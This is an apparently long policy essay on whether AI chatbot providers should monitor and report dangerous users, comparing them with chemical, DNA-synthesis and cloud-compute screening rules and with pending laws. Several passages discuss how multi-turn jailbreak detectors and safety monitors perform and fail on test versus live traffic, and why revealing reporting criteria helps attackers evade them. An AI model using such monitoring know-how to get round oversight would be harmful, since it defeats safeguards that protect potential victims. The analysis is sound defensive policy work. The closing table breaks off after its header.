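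Leakage is common among people who go on to attack. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found it in most completed shootings and significantly more often in averted ones. One reason is that people can more easily stop a plan they have heard about. Some attackers may also have told people who never reported it. The study suggests another reason, which is that suspects in averted cases most often had a grievance, probably against other people, that those around them were more likely to know about.

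Such research starts with attackers and looks back at what they said, whereas a provider sees a statement and must estimate the chance of an attack. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out that only a tiny fraction of the many people who show the same warning signs commit a mass shooting, and that leakage can take the form of a joke.

Suppose 20 people in a country carry out attacks in a year and 12 of them reveal their plans beforehand, while 60,000 others make similar remarks and do nothing. Then 60% of attackers give a warning, but only about one in 5,000 people who make such remarks is an attacker. To find the real proportion, researchers would need to follow everyone who made such remarks, including those whom nobody reported. They would also have to allow for serious threats that came to nothing because a friend or the police intervened.

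It is unclear how far these findings apply to chatbots. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* separates leakage from the broader idea of "leaking", which includes observable threats, preparations and interest in earlier crimes. A conversation with a chatbot could fit either idea, but the user may think of it as private. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported said she used Claude as a diary. People may tell a chatbot real plans that they would hide from friends, but also many more violent fantasies that they never intend to act on.

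### How far reviewers agree

Checklists can help reviewers apply the same standard. One such checklist, TRAP-18, covers signs that include planning an attack, identifying with earlier attackers and a sudden increase in activity related to a target. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* examines whether different assessors using TRAP-18 reach similar ratings from the same evidence (reliability) and whether those ratings measure what they should (validity).

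Assessors need evidence from outside a chat to judge some of the signs, such as a first act of violence or a growing obsession that comes with a decline in the person's work and social life. A chat reviewer knows about these only if the user mentions them. High agreement among assessors with a full case file would therefore not prove that reviewers agree when they see only the chat.

Simple agreement rates can also make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 15 as dangerous, but only five of their choices overlap. They agree on 98% of the conversations, mostly because both dismiss the obviously harmless ones. Of the 25 conversations that at least one of them marked as dangerous, they agree on only five. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that allows for agreement by chance, would be about 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement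 and 0 is what chance would produce.

Language models also disagree when they act as reviewers. Pramod and colleagues had different models mark the message at which each of 40 simulated conversations first became harmful, and the models chose the same message in 67.5% of cases. Reviewers who choose different messages could still agree that the conversation was dangerous, but the timing matters for a rule that requires a report within a fixed time after suspicion arises.

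### From test sets to live traffic

About half of the conversations in that team's main comparison were harmful. If software catches 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, about nine in ten of its alarms are correct. On a service with one attacker per ten million users, as in the earlier chat example, the same error rates would produce about a million false alarms for each correct one.

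Some scoring methods hide this problem. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.94 for a detector tested on 14,038 conversations. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught, so it depends on how many harmful cases the researchers put in the test. The detector also had half the false alarm rate of its strongest competitor, Claude Opus 4.7. That advantage is more likely to carry over to a live service, if the harmless conversations in the test resemble real ones.

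Small tests cannot show that a monitor's false alarm rate is low enough for a large service. A monitor that raised no false alarms on 583 harmless conversations could still plausibly have a false alarm rate as high as 0.5%. At that rate, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users could flag six million innocent people every week.

Artificial conversations can also be too easy for detectors to classify. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports almost perfect ranking scores for existing detectors on conversations written by software. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3's score fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. A provider that tested both only on artificial conversations might have thought them equally good.

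Other tests are deliberately harder than normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention. OpenAI also tested the model with "safety context", which brings together warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on every set, but these tests measure whether the model responds safely, not whether a reviewer would learn about the user. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult test cases do not represent average traffic.

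A better test would run the software on live traffic without acting on its alarms, as Cunningham and colleagues did. This shows how many ordinary users the software would affect, but not how many attackers it misses. To estimate how many it misses, the provider could let independent testers open ordinary accounts and follow realistic scripts over several weeks, without telling the reviewers which accounts belonged to testers. This would check the whole process, including whether a reviewer referred the case. The police would need to know about the test so that they did not send officers to a tester's home.

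If the provider referred 60 of 80 such accounts, the estimated referral rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 65% to 83%. The result would depend on the scripts, so the testers should vary them and include plans that develop slowly. They should also run harmless accounts that look suspicious, such as a crime novelist's or a virologist's, because otherwise a provider could score highly by reporting everyone who seemed slightly unusual.

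## Where the comparison between chemicals and AI services holds and fails

The case for making AI providers report suspicious users, as chemical sellers report suspicious buyers, rests on five premises:

1. A harmful project has to pass through the supplier.
2. The supplier can tell unusual use from ordinary use.
3. Someone can join up one person's activity across suppliers.
4. An authority can act on a report in time.
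5. The burden on lawful users is small.

Chemical sales do not fully meet these conditions either. Drug producers have switched to unlisted substances, and buyers have split their purchases across many shops. Failing one condition therefore does not defeat the case for AI reporting, but each failure means that reports catch fewer dangerous people or trouble more harmless ones.

### Chemicals run out, but users can copy answers

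Every bomb or batch of methamphetamine needs its own supply of chemicals, which is why closing a few suppliers in 1995 made methamphetamine scarce for months. Because the chemicals are physical goods, the police can also intervene after the sale. They can find the chemicals in a search, or quietly replace them with something harmless, as MI5 did in England in 2004.

An AI provider supplies information, which a user can save, pass on and use again years later, so a limit on quantity, the simplest of the chemical rules, has no useful counterpart for AI services. The police cannot take back what someone has learned. Some of the information is in textbooks, and a chatbot's refusal to provide that part only delays the user.

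Users can also change supplier easily. People banned by one company can move to another company's model, or use several from the start, as de Mello Barreto pointed out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025). Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider to report them, and the company that released the model cannot recall the copies. The drug trade needed new factories and smuggling routes to shift its supply, while a chatbot user may need only a download.

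De Mello Barreto warns that some companies may choose not to look for suspicious activity if the law requires them to report only what they discover. They could move towards models that run on the user's own device, or towards encryption that lets the provider process data without seeing it.

Open-weight models weaken a reporting duty less the further they trail the best monitored models. If a leading chatbot acquires a dangerous ability nine months before open-weight models do, anyone who needs that ability during those months has to use a service that might report them. Afterwards, the service will mostly catch people who do not know or care that they have an alternative. As long as monitored models stay ahead, they will have some abilities that open-weight models lack, but providers have to keep updating what they watch for.

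Catching careless people is still worthwhile. Khalid Aldawsari gave a chemical supplier his real name, and a man in Florida told ChatGPT for weeks how he would kill his former girlfriend. Suppose 100 people want a chatbot's help with an attack, and 60 of them use mainstream services, 25 use a rival that hardly monitors anyone, and 15 run an open-weight model. If the mainstream services report half of their dangerous users, the police will learn of 30 of the 100. Those reports would be useful, although the 15 who can run their own model are probably more capable than the average attacker.

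Reports also lose less of their value than refusals do when a user switches to another AI service. A refusal achieves little if the user gets the same answer elsewhere, but a report gives the police a name they can still use after the switch. The chemical rule on reporting attempted purchases therefore applies to AI better than the limits on sales do.

### Eighteen substances against every possible question

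The EU's explosives rules cover 18 substances. A seller's staff can learn which of their products contain one, and they know roughly who buys them, so a shuttle driver who wants a salon's supplies stands out. Chatbot users ask about everything, and there is no normal level of interest in toxicology to compare a user against. A chemical also stays the same whatever the buyer calls it, while a user can word a request for the same help in countless ways.

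The AI provider instead has the user's own account of the purpose. Over several weeks, a chatbot user may describe a grievance, name a victim and complain that an experiment has failed, without being asked. The provider can also use the chatbot to ask what an answer is for, as a careful seller would. Users can lie, but a lie gets harder to keep up as the conversation goes on, and someone who claims to be a vaccine researcher may reveal in the next question that they have never worked in a laboratory.

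Bayes' rule shows how informative those words would have to be. The earlier examples had one diverter per 10,000 honest purchases and one attacker per ten million chat users. For one report in 100 to be correct, a warning sign has to be about 100 times as common among diverters as among honest buyers, or about 100,000 times as common among attackers as among other chat users. An interest in dangerous germs falls far short of that second ratio, but a named victim, a recently bought gun and a date might reach it when they appear together.

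Two weaker signs could also reach 100,000 together if each were about 320 times as common among attackers as among other users and the two were independent. Often they will not be independent, because the same innocent explanation can account for both. For example, a novelist who asks how a poison works is also more likely than other people to describe a murder.

### Which AI signal the chemical rules fit

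A series of harmless-looking requests that builds a dangerous capability resembles precursor buying more closely than the other AI signal does. The methods used for chemicals could work on such a series in a narrow field such as biology, where experts can list the dangerous subjects, employers can confirm what professional users do, and a provider can notice when someone's requests no longer match their declared purpose. A general chatbot lacks all three conditions because it serves people who declare no trade and may ask about anything, so the methods are hardest to apply there, despite the resemblance.

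A stated intention to hurt someone is closer to what a teacher or a bartender might overhear and report than to a chemical purchase, and a list of goods doesn't help anyone recognise it. But once someone recognises a threat, the chemical rules offer a good procedure for passing it on: a contact point staffed day and night, a deadline, a report that includes the facts behind the suspicion, and a duty to report even if the firm has refused the customer. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had to ask the government of British Columbia how to reach the police. A legislator could sensibly apply the reporting procedure to threats and the customer checks to specialist tools.

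### Adding up one person's requests

NPLEx, the logbook that American pharmacies share, can add up purchases because every box is measured in the same unit and every buyer shows identification. Conversations have no common unit to add up, so if someone works out half of a plan with one chatbot and half with another, somebody has to read both conversations to recognize the plan. There may also be nothing to link the two accounts if neither company has identified the user. An equivalent of NPLEx for AI services would require identity checks on hundreds of millions of people and a shared system for comparing their private conversations.

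Providers could share much less and still learn something. De Mello Barreto argues for central reporting so that developers can warn each other about users who pose a risk on several platforms. When a provider bans someone for planning violence, it might give a clearing house only the reason for the ban and a phone number or payment details. The clearing house could then match a second ban for the same reason to the first. This scheme would miss anyone who stayed below each company's threshold for a ban, which is the case NPLEx handles best.

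On the other hand, an AI provider often has fewer separate records to combine. Many people use one chatbot for everything, so a single account can hold months of one person's plans. Shoppers go to different shops for different things, so no pharmacy or beauty shop has a comparable record.

### Whether anyone can act in time

Chemical purchases usually give investigators some time before an attack, and they leave evidence. The FBI had about three weeks to investigate Aldawsari, and his apartment held physical evidence.

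The time available to act after a suspicious AI conversation varies much more. Police may have a day to respond to a threat against a school. They may have a year to stop someone who is slowly learning to make a weapon, but at first they will have little to find, because that person may have bought nothing and broken no law. A visit at that stage would be like visiting Anders Breivik before he had rented the farm where he built the bomb. If a user directs an AI agent to break into a computer network, the attack may be over before a reviewer opens the file.

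Distance adds to the delay. A European shop reports to the authorities of the country where the customer tried to buy, but a provider in California may have a dangerous user in any country. OpenAI's report about a Brazilian farmer, for example, went through the FBI and a ministry.

A provider can, however, stop serving a user at once, whereas a chemical seller cannot empty a customer's garage. In a cyberattack, cutting off the account does the urgent work and the report serves the later investigation. For a slow project, the report becomes much more valuable if the police can put it beside other evidence. Suppose that a country of 50 million people produces 1,000 AI reports a year about worrying chemistry questions and 1,000 reports about chemical purchases. If both lists were random, the expected number of people on both would be

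1,000 × 1,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.02

A single match between the lists would therefore justify a visit. The names on the lists are not random, since an amateur chemist could easily appear on both, but an officer could probably recognise that explanation quickly. Comparing the lists only works if the same office receives both kinds of report and the AI provider knows the user's real name.

### What lawful users give up

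A know-your-customer check on chemical buyers affects only people who want a listed product. Stricter controls can be more burdensome, as when Mississippi required a prescription for a common cold medicine.

Monitoring a chatbot affects every user on every subject. Bank records reveal a good deal about a person, but de Mello Barreto notes that conversations with an AI can directly expose intimate thoughts and relationships, and may therefore have stronger constitutional protection. People who fear a report may also stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, and the provider then loses both the chance to direct them to help and the evidence that they might be dangerous.

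Narrower monitoring would reduce the burden. De Mello Barreto suggests software that looks only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. The law could forbid providers from sending the government conversations the software had not flagged, require them to delete the collected data after a set time, and bar the police from using it to pursue other crimes. American law already restricts the use of pharmacy logbooks in a similar way.

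These safeguards suit reports about biological weapons quite well. They are much harder to apply to threats against a former partner or a colleague, because such threats come up in the kind of personal conversation the safeguards are meant to protect.

### DNA by mail order

Synthetic DNA falls somewhere between a chemical and an AI answer. A laboratory sends a supplier a sequence, which is pure information, and the supplier builds the molecule and delivers it. After scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically in 2002, private organisations began working to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By the mid-2000s, these organisations had developed software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily to screen orders.

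A DNA supplier that screens orders uses software to compare them with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the product. People who develop vaccines order some of the same sequences, so a match does not show bad intent, and someone has to ask the customer about it. Suppliers are in effect checking a text against a list, much as chemical controls check substances against one. An AI provider cannot do this as neatly, because a question about a germ has no fixed wording to compare.

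A buyer could evade screening by dividing an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raises this objection to the newest American policy on synthetic DNA in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Science. The policy sets a minimum length for screening, and Esvelt is concerned that buyers could order shorter pieces from different companies.

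### The American rules of 2026

In 2024, the US government made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on laboratories buying synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from suppliers that followed its screening rules. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace this framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

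NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new screening system. Approved suppliers must send orders above the minimum length through a "screener", a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also check who their customers are, pass on flagged orders and keep the records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

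The biggest change is that the government will check the screening. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now also send test orders to screeners and suppliers to see what they catch. Few AI providers' monitoring systems have faced a comparable government test.

Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. This could reduce the under-reporting seen among opioid distributors, because a screener does not lose a sale by reporting an order. However, a screener that depends on suppliers' fees may still feel some pressure not to report. Screeners could also over-report. If they report every match before anyone has asked the customer about it, the FBI will receive many reports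 about legitimate customers such as vaccine laboratories.

Independent screeners might also help detect split orders, because a screener that served several suppliers could compare their orders, which no single supplier can do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American industry of independent screening companies. But if that produces many competing screeners, they will have to compare confidential orders with each other, as suppliers would have to do without them.

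The policy covers only buyers who receive federal research money. Suppliers that serve both public and private laboratories may decide to screen everyone, but NTI observes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, and researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for one in an open letter in June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The companies have a commercial reason to support such a law, since firms that screen customers now compete with firms that don't. An AI provider that reports more users than its rivals do could be in the same position.

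Hopkins suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. That pressure would also work on a foreign chatbot company that sells subscriptions in the United States, but it does not affect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Benchtop DNA synthesisers pose a problem similar to that of open-weight models, because they make DNA in the customer's laboratory, where no supplier handles the order. The American policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned that the rule does not cover the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it. Buybacks would not work for an open-weight model, since nobody can buy back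 a file that thousands of people have copied.

Gronvall also points out that DNA can be modified without synthesising it from scratch, so the premise that a project must go through the supplier is only partly true of DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well as screening.

### The proposed European duty to report

The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) would apply whether or not a buyer receives public money. It would require suppliers and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions in listed "biotechnology products of concern", a duty that resembles the one for explosives precursors. They would have to send each report to a national contact point with links to the police, within 24 hours of deciding that the transaction was suspicious.

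The proposed warning signs, like those for explosives, concern the customer's story and behaviour. They include an intended use that does not match the customer's job, delivery to a home address, a request for unusual secrecy and a change of recipient after the order. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, suppliers would also have to assess a customer's "legitimate need" for each transaction and keep records for three years.

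The draft is stricter in one respect than the explosives regulation, which lets a seller complete a suspicious sale as long as the seller reports it. A DNA supplier would have to refuse. Refusing keeps the product from the customer but also warns them. Given how much harm a dangerous pathogen could do, refusing is probably the better choice.

Member states could fine a supplier up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. If suppliers respond as banks do in Takáts's model, such a large fine could make them report almost everyone. The draft's audits, test purchases and simulation exercises should lessen that danger by showing how well a supplier's checks work. Under the draft, suppliers should also not report a transaction they have already reported under another law, which would save work but could leave one authority unaware of it.

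For AI models used in biology, the Commission proposes reports about the models, not their users. A group of up to 25 experts could send an alert if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model posed a systemic biological risk. The alert would include a contact at the developer and the facts behind the concern. Under the draft, ordering dangerous DNA under a false story could prompt a report, but these alerts would not identify someone who used an AI model to design that DNA.

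None of this is law yet. EU ministers were still debating the act in June 2026, and they disagreed over a different part of it that would give drug companies longer monopolies (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026).

### How much to reveal about the checks

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030. More than 80% of DNA companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Buying should stay cheap and easy for honest customers. Another goal is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that dangerous buyers can't easily find out which companies might let an order through.

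An example shows why the ambiguity matters. Suppose 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those would recognise a dangerous one. A buyer who picks a company at random then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of choosing one that would notice, but a buyer who knows which companies do not screen can order from one of them with almost no risk of being noticed.

Under the new American policy, by contrast, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that laboratories know where to buy. A company's absence from the list suggests that it may not screen, but does not prove it. AI providers face a similar choice about whether to publish their criteria for reporting users. Publishing them in detail would let outsiders judge whether they are fair, but it would also let careful attackers learn what to avoid saying. Independent inspectors could see the details without making them public.

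### A chatbot, a biology tool and rented computers

AI services differ from each other almost as much as they differ from chemical shops. The table compares a general chatbot, a biology tool open only to vetted institutions, and a company that rents out computing power for training AI models. The numbers of customers and wrongdoers are invented, apart from ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. To keep the comparison fair, each service is assumed to have a check that catches 90% of wrongdoers and wrongly flags 1% of other customers.

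| | General chatbot | Vetted biology tool | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways round it | Rival chatbots and open-weight models | Unvetted tools and stolen accounts | Other providers and privately owned machines |
| Main warning sign | What the user writes | Work that does not fit the declared purpose | Very heavy use, or an identity that does not check out |
| What could join activity | A shared list of banned users | The institution's name and approved project | Verified company names and billing records |
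| Fastest response | End the chat or close the account | Suspend access and call the institution | Cut off the computing power |
| What lawful users give up | Private conversations | Time, and some secrecy about research | Details of the business |
| Customers, of whom wrongdoers | 1.2 billion, 120 | 50,000, 10 | 2,000, 10 |
| True and false flags | 108 and 12 million | 9 and 500 | 9 and 20 |
| Precision | 0.0009% | 1.8% | 31% |

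A general duty to report anything suspicious in chatbot conversations would overwhelm the police. A duty could still work if it covered only explicit, serious threats and, after expert review, the most dangerous technical projects. Chatbots lack most of the features that make chemical reporting manageable, so reports would have to rely on the user's own words instead.

The biology tool fits the chemical model best. A hospital laboratory might have access to the tool to study one virus, and one of its accounts might begin asking about an unrelated toxin. The provider can call the hospital's safety officer, much as a wholesaler can call a salon. If a new project explains the questions, no report is needed. If nobody at the hospital knows about the work, the provider can report a verified name, a declared purpose and a clear departure from it, which is about as much as a chemical seller could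 report. With 500 false flags, a few staff could make all the calls. The vetting is of little use, however, if an open-weight tool can do the same work, because attackers would use that tool and only honest researchers would fill in the forms.

Providers can measure rented computing power, an advantage that the other two services lack. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checking customers who use more than a set amount of computation. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip and can convert those hours into a total number of operations without looking at the customer's data. They would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile from the government. The proposal combines two American rules for drug precursors, one covering extraordinary quantities and the other covering particular people whom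 the Attorney General has described.

Egan and Heim note that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot retrieve an exported chip or control its use. In this respect cloud computing is also easier to control than a chemical, which the seller no longer controls after delivery.

Heavy use of computing power shows that a customer may be training a powerful model, but not why. Egan and Heim's proposal covers the development of advanced models rather than their everyday use, so it would not detect someone who rents a little computing power to run an open-weight model. A customer could also spread a large project over several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to work with each other and with the government.

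The threshold would need regular revision too. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After two years, a model with the same ability as one originally at the threshold would need only a ninth of the computation, and its developer would no longer be checked. Lowering the threshold would restore the check but also cover many more ordinary businesses. If the number of customers covered rose from 2,000 to 20,000 and the number of wrongdoers only from 10 to 12, the same check would correctly flag about 11 customers and wrongly flag about 200, and its precision would fall from 31% to 5%.

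## Reporting duties proposed for AI providers

A law on dangerous AI users could ask very little of providers or a great deal. From weakest to strongest, it could:

1. make providers publish their criteria for calling the police;
2. protect providers that report a user in good faith;
3. require a report when a provider already knows of a danger;
4. require providers to check who their customers are and keep records;
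5. require providers to look for dangerous users.

A hypothetical case helps compare these options. Over three weeks, a man tells a chatbot that his former manager ruined his life. He describes shooting the manager and asks what time the office car park empties. He does not mention a date or a gun, and the provider has only his email address. Software flags the account. One reviewer thinks he means it, another thinks he is venting, and the provider bans him without telling anyone.

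### Publishing the criteria

Canada's Safe Social Media Act is among the weaker proposals, although the minister responsible cites the Tumbler Ridge shooting to defend it. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) covers large internet chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which would include ChatGPT but probably not a specialist biology tool.

Operators would submit a "digital safety plan" to a new Digital Safety Commission. Section 58 requires the plan to describe the "criteria and processes, if any" by which the operator decides whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The words "if any" mean that an operator with no criteria could comply by saying so.

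The public would see less than the Commission. The published plan must omit the circumstances of each notification and may omit confidential technical information. A company might claim that its detailed criteria are confidential technical information. The number of notifications would normally be public. The list does not include the number of accounts that a company banned for violence without telling the police, which would show how selective its referrals are, but regulations could add it.

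Section 17 may matter more. It directs the Commission to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The risk need not be imminent, so the threshold could be lower than OpenAI's, and the angry man might meet it. But the bill's list of violations does not include ignoring the guidelines, so the provider that banned him and told nobody would probably face no penalty. In a lawsuit, a court could still treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does.

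The bill would also let employees complain to the Commission about their company's safety measures and ask it to keep their names confidential. Some OpenAI employees had urged the company to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and under this bill they could have taken their concerns to the Commission.

Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks the public should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them, and sees no need for a law requiring more disclosure to the police. Publishing the criteria would let the public do this. It would help the manager in the example only if the publicity led the provider to improve its rules.

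None of this is in force. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The debate it describes is mainly about the definition of hate and barring under-16s from social media. The government has a majority, so the sections on the police will probably change only if the minister wants them to. After the amendments, the cabinet must appoint the Commission's members, and the Commission must publish draft regulations for comment, according to the law firm Torys (2026).

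### Protecting reports made in good faith

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the government the contents of customers' communications. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, explains that the act already makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The act does not require providers to use this exception.

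The exception clearly covers a threat to attack a school tomorrow. It applies less clearly to the angry man, who mentioned no date, and hardly applies to someone who spends a year learning to make a pathogen. De Mello Barreto notes that companies also rely on users' consent to their privacy policies, but that the legal strength of this consent is often doubtful. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider not to report the man.

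Congress could remove the doubt by protecting any good-faith report about a serious danger, imminent or not. It has given similar protection to pharmacies that hand their logbooks to the police. This protection would impose little burden and would not require anyone to report.

If the law protected AI providers only when they filed a report, a provider would be safe reporting a harmless user but could still be sued for failing to report a dangerous one, so a cautious lawyer would advise reporting both. A better law would also protect a provider that investigated properly, wrote down its reasons and decided not to report.

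### Reporting what a provider already knows

The US law on child sexual abuse material is the obvious model for a compulsory reporting duty. A provider that actually knows of such material must report it to the national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible, but does not have to search for it. Van Dort cites fines of up to $850,000 for the largest providers and $600,000 for others, with higher fines for repeated failures.

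That omission has helped the law survive in court. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so it does not stop a company from searching its own service. The defendant in *United States v. Rosenow* argued that the reporting law had in effect made companies search for the government. A federal appeals court disagreed, and de Mello Barreto quotes its explanation that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If Congress did order providers to search, defendants could argue that the providers were acting as government agents and ask courts to exclude the evidence, which could weaken the prosecutions the order was meant to make possible.

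Van Dort wants a similar reporting duty for serious threats of violence, but "actual knowledge" is harder to define for threats. An employee who opens an illegal image can usually tell what it is, but one who reads a user's angry messages about his manager can't know whether he will shoot the manager. A duty limited to known plans would not cover that user, and extending it to every violent message would cover crime novelists. The law would have to rely on suspicion, as the chemical rules do, and specify whose suspicion counts when two reviewers disagree. It would also have to specify whether a company knows about a flag that nobody has read, because a company could avoid the duty by leaving flags unread if they didn't count as knowledge.

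A legal threshold might also change less than people expect. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants one national threshold for all AI companies, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian radio station 620 CKRM that a legal baseline would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, the law would mainly affect providers with weaker policies, and OpenAI might still have decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Van Dort also accepts that a reporting duty might not resolve cases as uncertain as that one.

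Van Dort cites Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act as a precedent. The article requires online services that store users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot. The act also forbids a general duty to monitor, so Article 18, like the American law on child abuse material, applies only to what a company happens to find.

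China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, impose a broader duty. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must act against the user, for example by issuing a warning or closing the account, keep the records, and report to the relevant authority. The article also requires providers to report illegal content they find, including their own models' output, so it combines reports of suspicious use with something close to incident reports.

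Article 14 is not limited to serious harm. Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, so the clause can cover a dissident as well as someone planning a murder. Yet it might not cover the angry man, because describing a shooting to a chatbot may not be illegal. A democratic legislature that copied the clause would need to specify which harms it covers and include legal preparations for them.

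### Customer checks and records

A report about the angry man would give the police an email address, which might take them a long time to trace. If the provider had checked his identity, officers could quickly find out whether he owned a gun or had threatened the manager before. Identity checks would also make it harder for him to open a second account after the ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The drawback is that hundreds of millions of harmless people would have to prove their identity before using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe.

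The Supreme Court upheld a similar duty for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 had required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions. According to De Mello Barreto, the Court upheld it because the government still needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered particular kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear use in law enforcement. Two later decisions held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they choose to give a company. On that reasoning, Congress could probably require AI providers to record their customers' names.

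The government would have more trouble requiring AI providers to store everyone's conversations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to location records held by a mobile phone company. Courts have since considered how revealing such data are, how much of a person's life they cover, and whether people can avoid the collection. De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations raise concerns on all three counts. The concern about avoiding collection is the weakest, because users choose what to type, but it will become stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary work tools.

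In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reporting duty would have depended on what the model could do, even if the company did not suspect the customer of anything. In January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. He left in place the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

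The proposal was narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies in that it covered only foreign customers. An American front company could have rented the same computers without being checked. Neither plan would have covered the angry man, who types into an app and doesn't rent computers.

Other American proposals about customer accounts mostly concern children. The CHATBOT Act, from senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Adults, including any who were planning a shooting, would not have to use these accounts.

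### Requiring providers to look

A Californian bill comes closest to compulsory monitoring. It would require operators of companion chatbots to run a system for detecting "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that, in context, reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). The committee says general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also act as companions.

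After the first such statement, the chatbot would display a warning and the number of a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop answering until a human moderator had read the statement in context, chosen a course of action and recorded the reasons. The operator would have to publish its policy, which could include notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but the bill does not require the operator to notify anyone.

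The bill would require a person to read what the angry man wrote if he described the shooting on Monday and again on Wednesday, but not if he described it every fourth day, because the count would restart each time. Restarting the count may be reasonable for a suicidal crisis, which is the bill's main concern, but it is a poor way to detect a plan that develops slowly. The bill has an advantage over a duty based on knowledge, because an operator could not avoid its requirements by leaving flags unread. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

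Under section 51 of Canada's bill, a chatbot must also immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and where a human will answer. Section 52 lets regulations add "any measures" for these situations. That wording might be broad enough to cover a compulsory call to the police, although the bill does not mention one.

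Section 12 of the bill provides that nothing in the act requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, nevertheless argues that the bill would require large-scale monitoring of private conversations.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so it could detect a threat and give the user a crisis number without alerting staff or keeping a record. The user loses much more privacy if the company stores the flag, has an employee read the conversation and sends it to the police. Section 51 requires none of those steps, though regulations under section 52 might.

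The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Must the provider look? | Must it report the user? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
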